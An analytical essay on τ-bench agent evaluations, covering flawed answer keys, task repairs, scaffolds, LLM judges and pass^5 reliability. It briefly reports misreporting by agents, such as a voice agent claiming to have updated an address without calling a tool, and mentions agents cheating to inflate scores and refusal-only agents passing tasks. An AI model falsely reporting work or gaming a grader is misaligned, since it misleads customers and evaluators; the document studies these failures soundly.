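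A 70% ceiling on airline implies that 15 tasks are impossible. A correct agent could presumably still pass some of the other nine flawed tasks with their old keys, as in the task with the free bags. Princeton University also counts 24 flawed airline tasks, but it excludes them instead of repairing them.

Some of the corrections are debatable. In one task, a customer says the airline has already approved a cancellation by phone. The old key left the booking in place, while the new one requires the agent to look it up and cancel it. An airline might well prefer the old key, since under the new one customers could get around the cancellation rules by claiming they had phone approval.

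### Instructions with missing details

Many of the simulated user's instructions left out details the key depended on. Cuadron and colleagues counted 31 such instructions among the 50 airline tasks and 53 among the 115 retail tasks. For example, a customer wants to pay with "the credit card" but has two cards on file, and only one matches the key. Yao and colleagues had tried to remove this kind of ambiguity in 2024.

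A vague instruction may cause an agent to fail a task in some trials but not others. Suppose a flawless agent attempts the 50 airline tasks. Answer keys make 15 of them impossible, and 22 of the other 35 have vague instructions that each cause the agent to fail one trial in ten. The agent would score 66% in single trials, 52% on pass^5 and 45% on pass^8. The one-in-ten rate is an assumption, because Cuadron and colleagues did not report how often vague instructions caused failures. They also published no pass^k scores, although they ran every task three times and could have calculated pass^3.

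### Better tasks or a better scaffold

The Amazon team also built a scaffold called SABER and tested it on both the original and the repaired tasks. Their results can be used to compare the effect of repairing the tasks with the effect of improving the agent.

SABER intervenes when the agent is about to change the database, which happens in 14% to 18% of its steps. A helper model describes the planned change in plain words and asks the simulated user to confirm it. The helper also reminds the agent of the most important rules. To keep the conversation manageable, it summarises earlier parts and brings back only those relevant to the customer's latest message.

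The team focused on database changes because of a statistical analysis of ordinary trials. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing database change cut the odds of success by 96%, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by 19%. Those cuts would lower a 50% chance of success to about 4% and 45%, respectively. The grading partly explains the difference, because an extra change usually leaves a database that doesn't match the answer key, while an extra lookup leaves the database as it was.

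The table shows single-trial success on the airline tasks.

| Tasks and scaffold | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, ordinary scaffold | 45.3% | 51.3% | 49.3% |
| Original tasks, SABER | 62.6% | 56.0% | 63.3% |
| Repaired tasks, ordinary scaffold | 78.9% | 72.1% | 58.5% |
| Repaired tasks, SABER | 82.0% | 80.3% | 78.2% |

Repairing the tasks raised GPT-5's score by 34 points, twice as much as the scaffold did. Adding the scaffold after the repairs raised it by only three more points. Qwen3-Thinking gained more from the scaffold than from the repairs, and needed both to catch up with the other two models.

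Only the scaffold's contribution is under-elicitation in the narrow sense, because the scaffold changes the agent, not the test. For GPT-5, that contribution is 17.3 points on the original tasks but 3.1 on the repaired ones. The repaired tasks give the better estimate, because some of the extra passes on the original tasks may have come from matching a wrong answer key. On the repaired tasks, the ordinary scaffold lowered GPT-5's score by about 3 points, Claude Sonnet 4's by about 8 and Qwen3-Thinking's by about 20. Faults in the tasks had lowered their scores by 34, 21 and 9 points, respectively.

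The repairs also changed the models' ranking. With the ordinary scaffold, GPT-5 came last on the original tasks and first on the repaired ones.

The repairs made less difference on retail, where a smaller share of the keys was wrong. With the ordinary scaffold, GPT-5 rose from 77.1% to 81.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 from 73.3% to 82.3%, and Qwen3-Thinking from 64.3% to 66.9%. Changing the scaffold had mixed effects. GPT-5 fell from 77.1% to 76.5% on the original retail tasks, although the paper's text describes this as a gain of 3.1 points. Claude Sonnet 4 lost about a point on the repaired tasks.

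### How far to trust the comparison

Each airline score is the average of three runs of 50 tasks. Its standard error is at most about four points, and the standard error of a difference between two scores is at most about six. GPT-5's 34-point gain from the repairs is far too large to be luck, but its three-point gain from the scaffold on the repaired tasks could easily be luck.

A bigger problem is that clearer instructions may have made the tasks easier. Cuadron and colleagues corrected the keys and extended the instructions at the same time, so their scores can't separate the two effects. If 15 tasks were impossible before the repair, and GPT-5 then passed them at its new average rate of 78.9%, they would add roughly 24 points to its score. The other ten points would have to come from something else, such as clearer instructions, keys that had failed only some correct trials, or chance.

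Some of the gain from clearer instructions is legitimate. If an instruction now specifies which credit card the customer wants to use, an agent no longer fails for charging a card that the customer accepted. But if the simulated user now volunteers a detail that the agent should have had to ask for, the task has become easier. Running the corrected keys with the old instructions would show how much of the gain came from the keys alone.

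The scaffold's gain has a similar weakness, because the simulated user is given instructions that the agent can't see. When SABER asks it to confirm a payment from the wrong card, the simulated user can object, and the agent gets a second chance. Real customers may be less careful, and even a simulated customer approved the wrong lamp in the 2024 failure review. However, the shop's policy already requires confirmation before a return, so the scaffold partly enforces what the agent should do anyway.

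The team tested the scaffold's reminders and confirmations, separately and together, with Qwen3-Thinking on the repaired airline tasks. The score rose from 58.0% to 68.0% with only the reminders, to 68.7% with only the confirmations, and to 78.7% with both. About half of the gain therefore didn't depend on help from the simulated user.

Qwen3-Thinking gained 20 points with a different Qwen model as its helper, but about 10 when it was its own helper. The 20-point gain is therefore partly a comparison between using one model and using two.

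### τ³-bench

Sierra released τ³-bench on 18 March 2026. It adds voice calls and a banking business in which the agent has to search 698 documents. It also includes more than 75 task fixes, which, according to Sierra's project page, draw on the Amazon audit. Sierra's announcement also credits other contributors, including Anthropic. The fixes remove wrong actions from the keys, clarify ambiguous instructions, correct impossible conditions and specify what the simulated user should do if its first choice is unavailable. The announcement lists the fixes under airline, retail and telecom, but the project page lists them under airline, retail and banking.

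The announcement gives no scores from before and after the fixes, so their effect is harder to judge than the effect of Amazon's repairs. Later scores are consistent with a higher ceiling. In OpenRouter's results of 3 December 2026, GPT-5.1 leads on airline with 80.0%, and 79 of the 141 entries score above 70%. The page still uses the name τ²-Bench, but its data label includes the word "verified", which suggests that OpenRouter uses repaired tasks. If it used the original tasks, these scores would mean that Amazon's ceiling of 70% was too low.

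Sierra's leaderboard shows similar results. LLM Reference's *tau-bench*, which collects published scores, reports Sierra's test of Qwen3.5-397B with four trials per task. Single-trial success was 81.5% on airline, 84.4% on retail and 97.8% on telecom. On OpenRouter, a model of the same name scores 79.5% on airline. The two testers used different simulated users, so the airline scores may be close partly by luck.

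On OpenRouter, 39 entries score between 75% and 80%, and none scores higher. OpenRouter takes this to mean that the best models still fail about one task in five and have room to improve. Scores could also cluster there if some tasks still had permanent faults. To find out, someone would have to read the trials that the leading models keep failing.

Some known faults remain. Required text must match exactly, so an agent that reports savings of $23,552.50 fails if the key lists "23553". An agent that refuses every request still passes the refusal tasks. Amazon's corrections did little about this, because four more airline tasks now require a database change, but four others, including the task with the $150 certificate, no longer do.

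The new banking tasks are much harder. GPT-5.2 succeeded in about 25% of trials at launch, and in only 40% when Sierra gave it the exact documents it needed. By May 2026, according to ZenML, GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4% in single trials and 20.6% on pass^4. Its pass^4 score would have been only 2% if it had been equally likely to succeed at every task.

Scores from different versions are easy to mix up. EvalScope's guide to running the test, *tau3 bench*, warns that the old and new versions have the same software package name and can't be installed side by side. LLM Reference's ranking lists telecom scores, retail scores and averages from several versions together. To tell whether an agent has improved, a reader has to check which tasks it attempted.

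### Failures in voice calls

When the tasks are mostly sound, most failures may be the agent's fault. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) tested voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI on 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks. The agents succeeded in 31% to 51% of trials in quiet calls with American accents, and in 26% to 38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. GPT-5 had reached 85% on the same tasks in text.

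Two people then examined 91 failed calls and decided whether the agent or the simulated user had made the first critical error. They agreed on 84% of the calls and settled the rest by discussion.

| Tasks examined | Failed calls | Agent at fault | Simulated user at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed in text, but failed by most voice agents in quiet calls | 43 | 34 (79%) | 9 (21%) |
| Passed by most voice agents in quiet calls, but not in realistic ones | 48 | 43 (90%) | 5 (10%) |

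Many of the agents' errors were obvious. Agents misheard names and email addresses even when the customer spelled them out, so they could not open the account. One agent told a customer, "I've updated your shipping address", without having called any tool.

However, the choice of tasks screened out most wrong answer keys before the review began. Ray and colleagues selected tasks for the first group only if both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 had passed them in text, which could hardly have happened with a task that fails every correct agent. The tasks in the second group were ones that most of the voice agents had already passed. The reviewers also could attribute failures only to the agent or the simulated user, not to a faulty key.

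The 79% and 90% figures therefore apply to voice agents on tasks that other agents, or the same agents in easier conditions, could pass. They don't show that agents cause 79% to 90% of all τ-bench failures. Even on these tasks, the simulated user caused 14 of the 91 failures, or 15%.

### Whether better benchmarks would be enough

The repairs could suggest that better benchmarks would make it unnecessary to read transcripts, and there is a good case for this. Anyone who compared the $150 certificate with the airline's policy could have found the mistake before running an agent. Correcting an answer key also improves every later test, while reading transcripts takes time and covers only the trials someone reads. τ²-bench's telecom tasks show that a program can build tasks and check their solutions in advance.

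τ-bench's original developers tried to build a good benchmark, but Amazon's team still found problems that their checks had missed. The team began to question the tasks after studying transcripts of agents' trials, then based its corrections on a review of the tasks themselves. Transcripts can show a reviewer which tasks to check first, but they were not the only useful evidence.

Task repair is also ongoing. Terminal-Bench's maintainers favour updating, removing and adding tasks over time. When stronger agents find unexpected solutions, as Claude Opus 4.5 did on CORE-Bench, someone has to review them and decide whether the answer key should accept them.

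Other faults arise only while the test is running, so a reviewer who reads only the task and its answer key would miss them. OpenRouter reports that its simulated user can end a conversation before the agent has finished, reveal its hidden instructions, or keep a stuck agent talking until the 200-step limit.

Even when a test has no errors, its score doesn't show why an agent failed. In one OpenRouter trial, GPT-4o mini tried to book a flight with payments that did not add up to the ticket price, then repeated the rejected call dozens of times until it ran out of steps. In another, it downgraded five bookings correctly but told the customer that this had saved $14,965 instead of $23,553. Both trials scored zero, but the company running the agent would need to fix a different problem in each case. Sierra now asks for full transcripts with results submitted to its leaderboard and marks a submission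 as verified only if it includes them.

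## May 2026: the transcript study that doubled pass^5 on τ-bench Airline

Amazon's repairs showed how much sound tasks raise single-trial scores on τ-bench, but not how much they raise pass^k. In May 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published a case study that measured the effect on pass^5. They had 13 models attempt the 50 original airline tasks five times each, used the transcripts to find flawed tasks, and recalculated the scores without them. Average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

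### From 3,250 trials to a list of suspects

The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They all ran in Sierra's simple tool-calling scaffold, not the few-shot scaffold that had leaked test examples. The researchers didn't change the tool-calling scaffold, so any losses caused by how it handles tool calls lower both scores.

Running 13 models on 50 tasks five times each produced 3,250 transcripts, which is a lot to read closely, so the researchers started with the grades. They looked for tasks that agents passed in fewer than 5% of trials (at most three passes in 65) and tasks that more capable agents failed relatively often. Stronger agents should do better on a task that is merely hard, but they may do worse if the answer key violates the airline's policy.

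The second signal is useful because agents sometimes pass flawed tasks. Princeton HAL publishes results for 13 agents on all 50 tasks and on the 26 tasks where Amazon's audit found no fault. The agents' average single-trial success rate is 44% on the full set and 62% on the 26 tasks, so they passed the other 24 in about a quarter of trials. A search for tasks that almost no agent passes would have missed the flawed tasks that account for most of those passes.

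The researchers used the suspicious tasks to write and refine a rubric, a step-by-step procedure for classifying a transcript. They used Docent to give GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the agent's prompt, the transcript, the agent's submission and the answer key, and to ask whether the trial should have counted as correct. They then checked every task by hand and decided the final list of flawed tasks themselves, with the models' verdicts as a starting point.

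### The rubric applied to one task

In three of the listed tasks, the answer key includes a travel certificate that the policy forbids. Cuadron and colleagues illustrated this fault with a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. Suppose an agent looks up the booking, confirms the delay and declines to issue a certificate. A model judging the agent with the rubric would go through five steps.

| Step | What the judge checks | Result for this trial |
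|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did the trial fail? If not, stop. | It failed, because the database contains no certificate. |
| 2 | Did the agent clearly break the written policy? If so, stop. | No. The policy forbids the certificate. |
| 3 | Did the agent ignore or contradict the customer's main requirements, with no ambiguity to explain it? If so, stop. | No, if the judge accepts that the agent had to refuse. |
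| 4 | Does the key conflict with the policy or with the data the tools returned, or do the instructions allow several reasonable readings? If none of these applies, stop. | The key conflicts with the policy. |
| 5 | Is a fault in the benchmark the best explanation for the failure? | Yes. The judge labels the trial a benchmark fault and cites evidence from the transcript. |

A very literal judge could go wrong at step 3 by blaming the agent and stopping there, because the customer asked for compensation and got none. The rubric has no instruction for requests that the policy forbids, although these are common in the airline tasks.

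The paper is also inconsistent about what the judges knew. They needed the grade to complete step 1, but according to the main text they did not see it. They may have received only failed trials, as the appendix suggests.

Other trials of the same task would get different labels. If the agent issued a $100 certificate, it would fail and break the policy, so the judge would stop at step 2. If it issued the $150 certificate, it would pass, so the judge would stop at step 1 even though the key is still wrong. The judge can identify this fault only if at least one agent follows the policy and fails.

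For the same reason, the rubric can't detect faults that only help agents, such as refusal tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing. That is reasonable in a search for scores that are too low, but the resulting list omits some of the benchmark's faults.

### Faults in half the tasks

Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks.

| Fault | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key conflicts with the policy | 9 | Five forbidden cancellations, three forbidden certificates and one forbidden change of destination |
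| The simulated user's instructions are ambiguous | 8 | The customer doesn't specify which booking to cancel, or how to pay |
| The database, a tool or the grading is wrong | 8 | A date of birth in the key differs from the one in the database; a tool for upgrading the cabin changes only the price |

Some of these faults are easy to confirm. If the key and the database contain different dates of birth, a reader can find the database's version in the transcript and compare it with the key. In two tasks, a type error makes correct actions fail, so the reader would see an agent do what the key requires and still fail. Such an error can happen when software treats the number 3 and the text "3" as different values.

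Ambiguous instructions are harder to identify because it can be unclear whether the instructions were ambiguous or the simulated user ignored them. In one task on the list, the simulated user departs from the plan and books a new flight. In another, it cancels a booking instead of requesting a certificate. GPT-5 flagged only the first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged only the second, and Amazon's audit flagged neither.

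### "Doubled" and "under-elicited by nearly 50%"

With five trials per task, a pass^5 of 20.8% on 50 tasks means that the average agent passed all five trials on 10.4 of them. The researchers removed half the tasks, and the average agent's pass^5 on the remaining 25 was 40.0%, or 10 tasks. The removed tasks therefore accounted for only 0.4 of the 10.4, so its pass^5 on those 25 was 1.6%.

Both descriptions of the result refer to the same difference of 19.2 percentage points. The corrected score is 92% higher than the original, so it "roughly doubles". The original is 48% lower than the corrected score, which is the source of the phrase "under-elicited by nearly 50%" in the paper's abstract.

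The researchers recalculated the average from the existing trials, leaving out half the tasks. They did not improve a prompt or rerun the agents, so "under-elicited" has its broad sense here.

Single-trial scores rise less than pass^5 when testers exclude flawed tasks. On Princeton HAL's pages, which use Amazon's slightly different list, the average single-trial score rises from 44% to 62%, a factor of 1.4. An agent may pass a flawed task occasionally, which adds to its single-trial score, but it rarely passes five times in a row, as pass^5 requires.

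### How accurate the judges were

Kirgis and colleagues compared the verdicts of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Amazon's audit with their own list. Precision is the share of a reviewer's flagged tasks that are also on the researchers' list. Recall is the share of tasks on the researchers' list that the reviewer also flagged.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Also on the researchers' list | Precision | Recall | Tasks agreed on |
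|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 36 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 40 of 50 |
| Amazon's audit | 24 | 20 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 41 of 50 |

The two models missed few of the flawed tasks but wrongly flagged many others. If the researchers had relied on GPT-5 alone, they would have thrown out 35 tasks and calculated pass^5 from the other 15.

Combining the models' flags would not have removed the need for a human check. At least one model flagged 39 tasks, including all 25 on the researchers' list, so a reviewer who trusted the models completely could have skipped only the 11 tasks that neither flagged. Twenty-nine tasks were flagged by both models, but the researchers considered seven of those sound.

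The number of transcripts may explain some of the false alarms. The paper does not explain how the judges' labels for separate trials were combined into one verdict per task. If one flagged transcript was enough, each additional transcript would raise the chance of a false alarm. A judge that wrongly attributes 2% of failed trials to the benchmark would have a 45% chance of flagging a sound task with 30 failed trials.

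The recall figures may be too favourable. The researchers checked the tasks after the models had produced their verdicts, and they do not mention hiding those verdicts from the reviewers. A reviewer who knows that a model has flagged a task may look harder for a fault in it. The researchers also measured accuracy on the same 50 tasks they had used to develop the rubric, so the figures don't show how well the rubric would work on another benchmark.

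### What the disagreements imply

The comparison with Amazon's audit is a better check, because Kirgis and colleagues learned of that audit only after finishing their own analysis. The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, judging 20 flawed and 21 sound, and disagreed on the other nine. Random flagging would have matched Kirgis and colleagues' judgments on about 25 tasks, since they flagged exactly half.

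Some of the disagreement looks like oversight. According to the case study, two of the tasks with forbidden certificates have the same fault, but Amazon's audit flagged only one of them. Kirgis and colleagues may have missed faults too. Amazon's team flagged four tasks that Kirgis's team considered sound, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged the same four, so some of the models' false alarms may be real faults. Measured against Amazon's list, Sonnet's recall would be 1.00.

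If the truth lies somewhere between the two lists, between 20 and 29 tasks are flawed. Had the researchers excluded only the 20 tasks on both lists, 30 would have remained, and the average agent would have had a perfect record on 10 to 10.4 of them. Average pass^5 would have been 33% to 35% instead of 40%, and the original score would have been too low by about 39% instead of 48%. The gain would still be large, but "doubled" would be an exaggeration.

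The choice of list matters more for a single agent, because each of the 25 remaining tasks accounts for four percentage points of its pass^5. Kirgis and colleagues published their verdict on every task, so a reader who disagrees with one can recalculate a score. Researchers who had both lists have not settled on one. Rabanser and colleagues, whose team includes Kirgis and Kapoor, used the 26 tasks that Amazon had not flagged.

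Reviewers can disagree even when they use the same policy. For *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) collected 2,160 trials of τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks, and Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 of them. They agreed in 84% of trials on whether the agent had handled the task correctly, but in only 65% on whether it had followed the policy. After they met to clarify the criteria, agreement on whether the agent had followed the policy rose to 74%. Much of that agreement would be expected by chance, because both people labelled most trials as compliant. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.31.

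More careful reading will resolve an oversight, but it won't settle what a policy means when two competent people interpret it differently. If careful reviewers can't agree on how a task should end, the task is unsuitable for τ-bench's grading, even if one of them is right.

### Guides to reading transcripts

Kirgis and colleagues base their method on four principles. The first is to decide what the analysis should establish, because that determines which errors matter. To find out whether a coding agent ever deletes a database, an evaluator needs only a few confirmed cases, so the search should miss as little as possible. To estimate how far off a score is, the evaluator must limit both missed cases and false alarms.

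The second principle is to make sure the record is complete. Im describes trials in which a second model checked each change to the database before the agent could make it. This checker saw only the first 800 characters of each message. In one trial it rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it could not confirm the order's status, which was at character 950 of the tool's response.

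The third principle is to refine the rubric by reading transcripts and then compare its labels with human labels, if possible on transcripts that were not used to develop it. The case study does not report using such a set.

The fourth is to compare the labels with the results. If a suspected problem is just as common in passed trials as in failed ones, it may not be causing the failures. The evaluator can calculate a risk ratio, which is the success rate with the problem divided by the success rate without it. If agents succeed in 20% of trials with a missing tool and 50% of the others, the ratio is 0.4. But the tasks with missing tools might also be harder for other reasons. Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims unless the evaluator has run an experiment or something close to one, such as adding the missing tool and testing again.

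They refer readers to a more detailed guide, *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). Its seven steps are to define the purpose, organise the logs, explore them, refine the question, build a scanner, validate it and use the results. A scanner is any automatic method of finding a pattern in logs, from a keyword search to a model with a rubric.

The guide's main example is a search for refusals in hacking exercises. The evaluators first searched for the terms "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but this missed refusals phrased differently. They switched to a model that sorted each transcript into one of four categories, from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal. Early versions of this classifier sometimes started working on the exercise instead of classifying the transcript, so the evaluators clarified the instructions.

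At detecting whether a model had refused, the scanner reached an F1 score of 0.998. F1 combines precision and recall into one score with a maximum of 1. At identifying τ-bench's flawed tasks, GPT-5 scored 0.77 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.83. A refusal is usually visible in the agent's words, but a judge can recognise a flawed task only by comparing the conversation, the policy and the answer key. Evaluators therefore have to validate a judge for each new question, and Dubois and colleagues recommend doing so again whenever the judge model changes.

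Several of their other recommendations would have strengthened the τ-bench study, such as hiding the scanner's verdicts from human raters and checking for bias towards similar models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were judging agents built on models from their own developers, so they might have excused those agents' failures too readily. The human check reduces this risk. The guide leaves open how many transcripts an evaluator needs for validation, and how quickly scanners become less reliable as transcripts get longer.

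The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, contributed to the guide. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* says that many of its lessons came from looking for cheating by agents, which inflates scores. In its earlier report on cheating, NIST (2025) expected transcript analysis by AI to become more valuable as evaluators ask how an agent solved a task, not only whether it did. It also called for more work on making these review systems reliable.

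### The cost of judges and their errors

Kirgis and colleagues discuss an objection to using models as judges at scale. Long transcripts need complicated rubrics, and the judges may make the same kinds of mistakes as the original grading. Someone then has to evaluate the judge, and perhaps whatever evaluates the judge, with no obvious place to stop. Having a leading model read million-token transcripts several times can also be very expensive. With a fixed budget, an evaluator might learn more from extra trials or tasks.

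They reply that transcript analysis can be useful without being perfect. Looking for one specific behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent judge. They also argue that reading a few transcripts closely is cheaper than running more trials and provides more information.

The argument about cost is convincing for conversations like those in τ-bench. An agent has to process the conversation so far at every step. If a trial takes 30 steps and the conversation grows steadily to 15,000 tokens, the agent processes about 225,000 tokens, while a judge that reads the transcript once processes 15,000. Discounts for repeated text would narrow the difference in cost. Im spent about $88 to run 2,160 trials and have a small model judge them. A second round of judging, with the policy included,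 cost $5.10. Leading models would cost more, and neither figure includes the time people spend checking the verdicts. Extra trials also would not reveal a wrong answer key, however many were run.

The concern about the judges' errors is more serious. When Im had GPT-4.1 mini judge each trial twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with τ²-bench's own grade only 56.2% of the time. It passed 92% of the trials that the benchmark had marked as failures. Using human labels, Im estimates that the benchmark's grades matched people's view of whether the agent had handled the task correctly in 82% of trials, compared with 58% for the judge.

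Using a better model as the judge did not solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the human labels in 74% of trials when it judged without the policy. With the policy, it marked 40 of the 55 trials that people had found correct in every respect as failures. An evaluator could make the same agents look much better or worse by changing the judge or its prompt.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes another way to misread a judge's ratings. In the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 rated the 50 airline tasks in τ³-bench. On most measures, these human-written tasks scored about as low as tasks generated by two small Llama models. The paper advises caution about the consistency scores, because τ³-bench's answer keys usually give only the final outcome, while the generated tasks describe the expected behaviour in more detail. A sound task can therefore get a low rating because of how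 it is written up.

These results are a good reason not to replace a benchmark's grades with a judge's verdicts. They are weaker evidence against the τ-bench case study, because its judges had an easier job. Im's judges had to decide without an answer key whether the agent had succeeded, while the case study's judges had both the key and the policy and had to decide whether a fault in the benchmark explained a failure.

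Im's human labels also support the case study's main finding. Im estimates that the benchmark wrongly failed the agent in 11% of trials and wrongly passed it in 7%.

A person can verify a fault in an answer key without trusting the model that flagged it, so evaluators don't need an endless series of judges to check one another. When a model flags the certificate task, it has to cite its evidence, and a person can open the policy and the key and see that they conflict. Ambiguous instructions are harder to settle, because no document determines how many readings of a request are reasonable, and another judge would only add another opinion.

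## How much of the recovered score is hidden capability

Leaving out the flawed tasks, on which the agents' pass^5 was only 1.6%, raised their average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. Kirgis and colleagues describe this rise as "substantial latent capability" that the flawed tasks had hidden, but the agents had already scored 40.0% on the sound tasks before the flawed ones were excluded.

### Whether to call it under-elicitation

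When an agent correctly declines to issue a forbidden certificate and the harness marks this as a failure, the test has under-elicited the agent in the broad sense. GPT-5's single-trial success on the airline tasks rose by 34 points after Amazon's repairs, with the same scaffold, which supports this reading.

The 40.0% comes from the same trials as the 20.8%, so it is no reason to expect a better scaffold to double the score. The recalculation leaves out the 25 flawed tasks, so we can't tell from these trials how often the agents would have passed them with correct keys.

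"Under-elicited" therefore describes the trials in which an agent did the right thing and failed, but not the whole 19.2-point gap, because agents would have failed some of these tasks anyway.

### If the flawed tasks were harder

The size of the understatement depends on how agents would do on the flawed tasks after a repair.

| pass^5 on the 25 flawed tasks after repair | pass^5 on all 50 tasks | How far 20.8% falls short |
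|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 20.8% | 0% |
| 20% | 30% | 31% |
| 40% | 40% | 48% |
| 60% | 50% | 58% |

The figure of "nearly 50%" is based on the assumption that the repaired tasks would be exactly as hard as the sound ones. They might be harder, because a complicated customer request gives both the person writing the answer key and the agent more chances to make a mistake.

Rabanser and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They used a language model to check trials for four kinds of violation: unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks, and giving in to attempts to get around the policy. Averaged over 13 agents, the model found violations in 19% of trials on the full 50 tasks and 14% on the 26 that Amazon's audit had not flagged. If both figures come from the same trials, the rate on the other 24 tasks was about 25%. Those tasks may have been harder to handle properly.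 The model may also have counted faults in the test as violations by the agents, such as the upgrade tool that changes only the price.

Other evidence suggests that the repaired tasks are not especially hard. Nine of the flawed tasks had answer keys that broke the policy, and in most of them the right response is to refuse. GPT-5 passed 78.9% of single trials on all 50 tasks in Amazon's repaired set, while the best of Princeton's 13 agents passed 83.1% on the 26 unflagged tasks. The gap would probably be wider if the repaired tasks were much harder. The comparison is rough because the agents differ and Amazon's clearer instructions may have made its tasks easier.

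The researchers began their search with tasks that agents often failed, which adds another bias because dropping low-scoring tasks raises an average even if every task is sound. Agents had perfect records on an average of 10.4 of the 50 tasks, so no choice of 25 tasks could have given an average pass^5 above 10.4/25, or 41.6%. A random choice would have given about 20.8%. The researchers' choice gave 40.0%, close to the maximum.

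The score would have jumped whether the faults caused the failures or the researchers had just removed whatever the agents couldn't do, so the jump is not itself evidence that the tasks were flawed. The evidence is in the tasks themselves. Amazon's team independently flagged 20 of the same 25, which makes it unlikely that many of them were merely hard. The eight tasks with ambiguous instructions are the most susceptible to a bias toward removing tasks that agents fail, because a reviewer who knows that agents keep failing a task will probably find it easier to see two meanings in the request.

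### Passes that nobody checked

Because the rubric examines only failed trials, the search could not find passes that should have been failures.

A do-nothing agent passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks. If those 19 are spread evenly, nine or ten of them are among the 25 sound tasks, and the do-nothing agent would have a pass^5 of 36% to 40% on the corrected set. The average agent scored 40.0%. The do-nothing agent might score even higher, because at least nine of the flawed tasks had keys that required a change to the database. It would fail those tasks, so more of its 19 passes could be among the sound ones.

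The working agents presumably earned most of their passes, but a few undeserved ones are enough to inflate pass^5. If one pass in 20 on the sound tasks was undeserved, independently of the others, only 77% of the perfect records would consist entirely of deserved passes, and the corrected pass^5 would be 31% instead of 40%. The undeserved passes would have inflated the original score in about the same proportion, so they affect the level of the corrected score more than the size of the jump.

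Such passes may not be rare, since Im estimated that the successor benchmark wrongly passed agents in 7% of trials. Kirgis and colleagues could have measured the rate on their own data by reading a sample of passed trials. They did not, so the 40.0% score corrects for most wrongful failures but still includes any wrongful passes.

### Unreliability on the sound tasks

If the faults had caused most of the variation between trials, agents should look more consistent once the flawed tasks are removed. Readers can check this on Princeton HAL's reliability dashboards, which list 13 agents for all 50 airline tasks and 13 for the 26 unflagged ones.

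The measure is called outcome consistency. In the February 2026 version of their paper, Rabanser and colleagues define it as the average over tasks of

1 − s² / (p(1 − p))

Here p is the share of a task's five trials that succeeded, and s² is the sample variance of the five results. The formula also has a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If all five trials agree, s² is zero and the task scores 1. If they disagree, s² is always 1.25 times p(1 − p), so the task would score −0.25. The published averages are consistent with counting these negative scores as zero. In Princeton University's *Claude 3.5 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, for instance, the average is 0.423, which is 11/26.

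Outcome consistency in this version is therefore the share of tasks on which all five trials had the same result. A task with one failure in five trials lowers the score as much as a task with two. In a later version, Rabanser and colleagues use the measure (2p − 1)², which gives 0.36 to a task with one failure and 0.04 to a task with two.

Outcome consistency averaged 0.52 on both lists, although average single-trial success was 44.4% on the full set and 62.0% on the unflagged tasks.

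The comparison assumes that both lists contain the same agents. GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, is on both, with 51.6% success and 0.44 consistency in Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)*, and 67.7% and 0.54 in Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The other 12 agents are probably the same too, since both lists come from the same project and have the same length. If one agent differed, the average success rate would shift by about four percentage points at most, and average consistency by less than 0.04.

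Together with the pass^5 scores, these averages show what happened to the tasks.

| Average agent | All 50 tasks | Sound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success in a single trial | 44% | 62% |
| Tasks passed in all five trials | 21% | 40% |
| Tasks with mixed results | 48% | 48% |
| Tasks failed in all five trials | 31% | 12% |

The right-hand column combines two slightly different lists of tasks. The pass^5 figure comes from the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound, and the figures for single trials and mixed results come from the 26 that Amazon's team had not flagged. The lists share 21 tasks. The share of tasks that always failed is the remainder after subtracting the other two groups, so it is approximate.

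The single-trial score on the sound tasks was 62.0, so the original score of 44.4 was about 28% too low. The original pass^5 score was about 48% too low.

But the agents were still unreliable on the sound tasks. Their scores fell 23.6 points from pass^1 to pass^5 on the full set, and 22.0 points on the sound tasks. The share of tasks with mixed results stayed at about 48% after the 25 tasks were removed, because the average agent had always failed about half of those and had mixed results on nearly all the others. An agent that passes 62% of single trials but has a pass^5 of 40% can do many tasks that it doesn't do reliably.

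Some of this remaining inconsistency may come from the simulated user, which made critical errors in 13% of the airline conversations that Sierra's reviewers checked.

The least successful agent on the full set passed only 21.3% of its trials but had the highest consistency of the 13 agents, at 0.72, because it failed every trial of so many tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues found a clearer improvement in calibration, which measures how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. They asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. On a scale where 1 is perfect, average calibration was 0.54 on the full set and 0.68 on the unflagged tasks. They explain that an agent that solves a task but is graded against a wrong answer key looks overconfident when it isn't.

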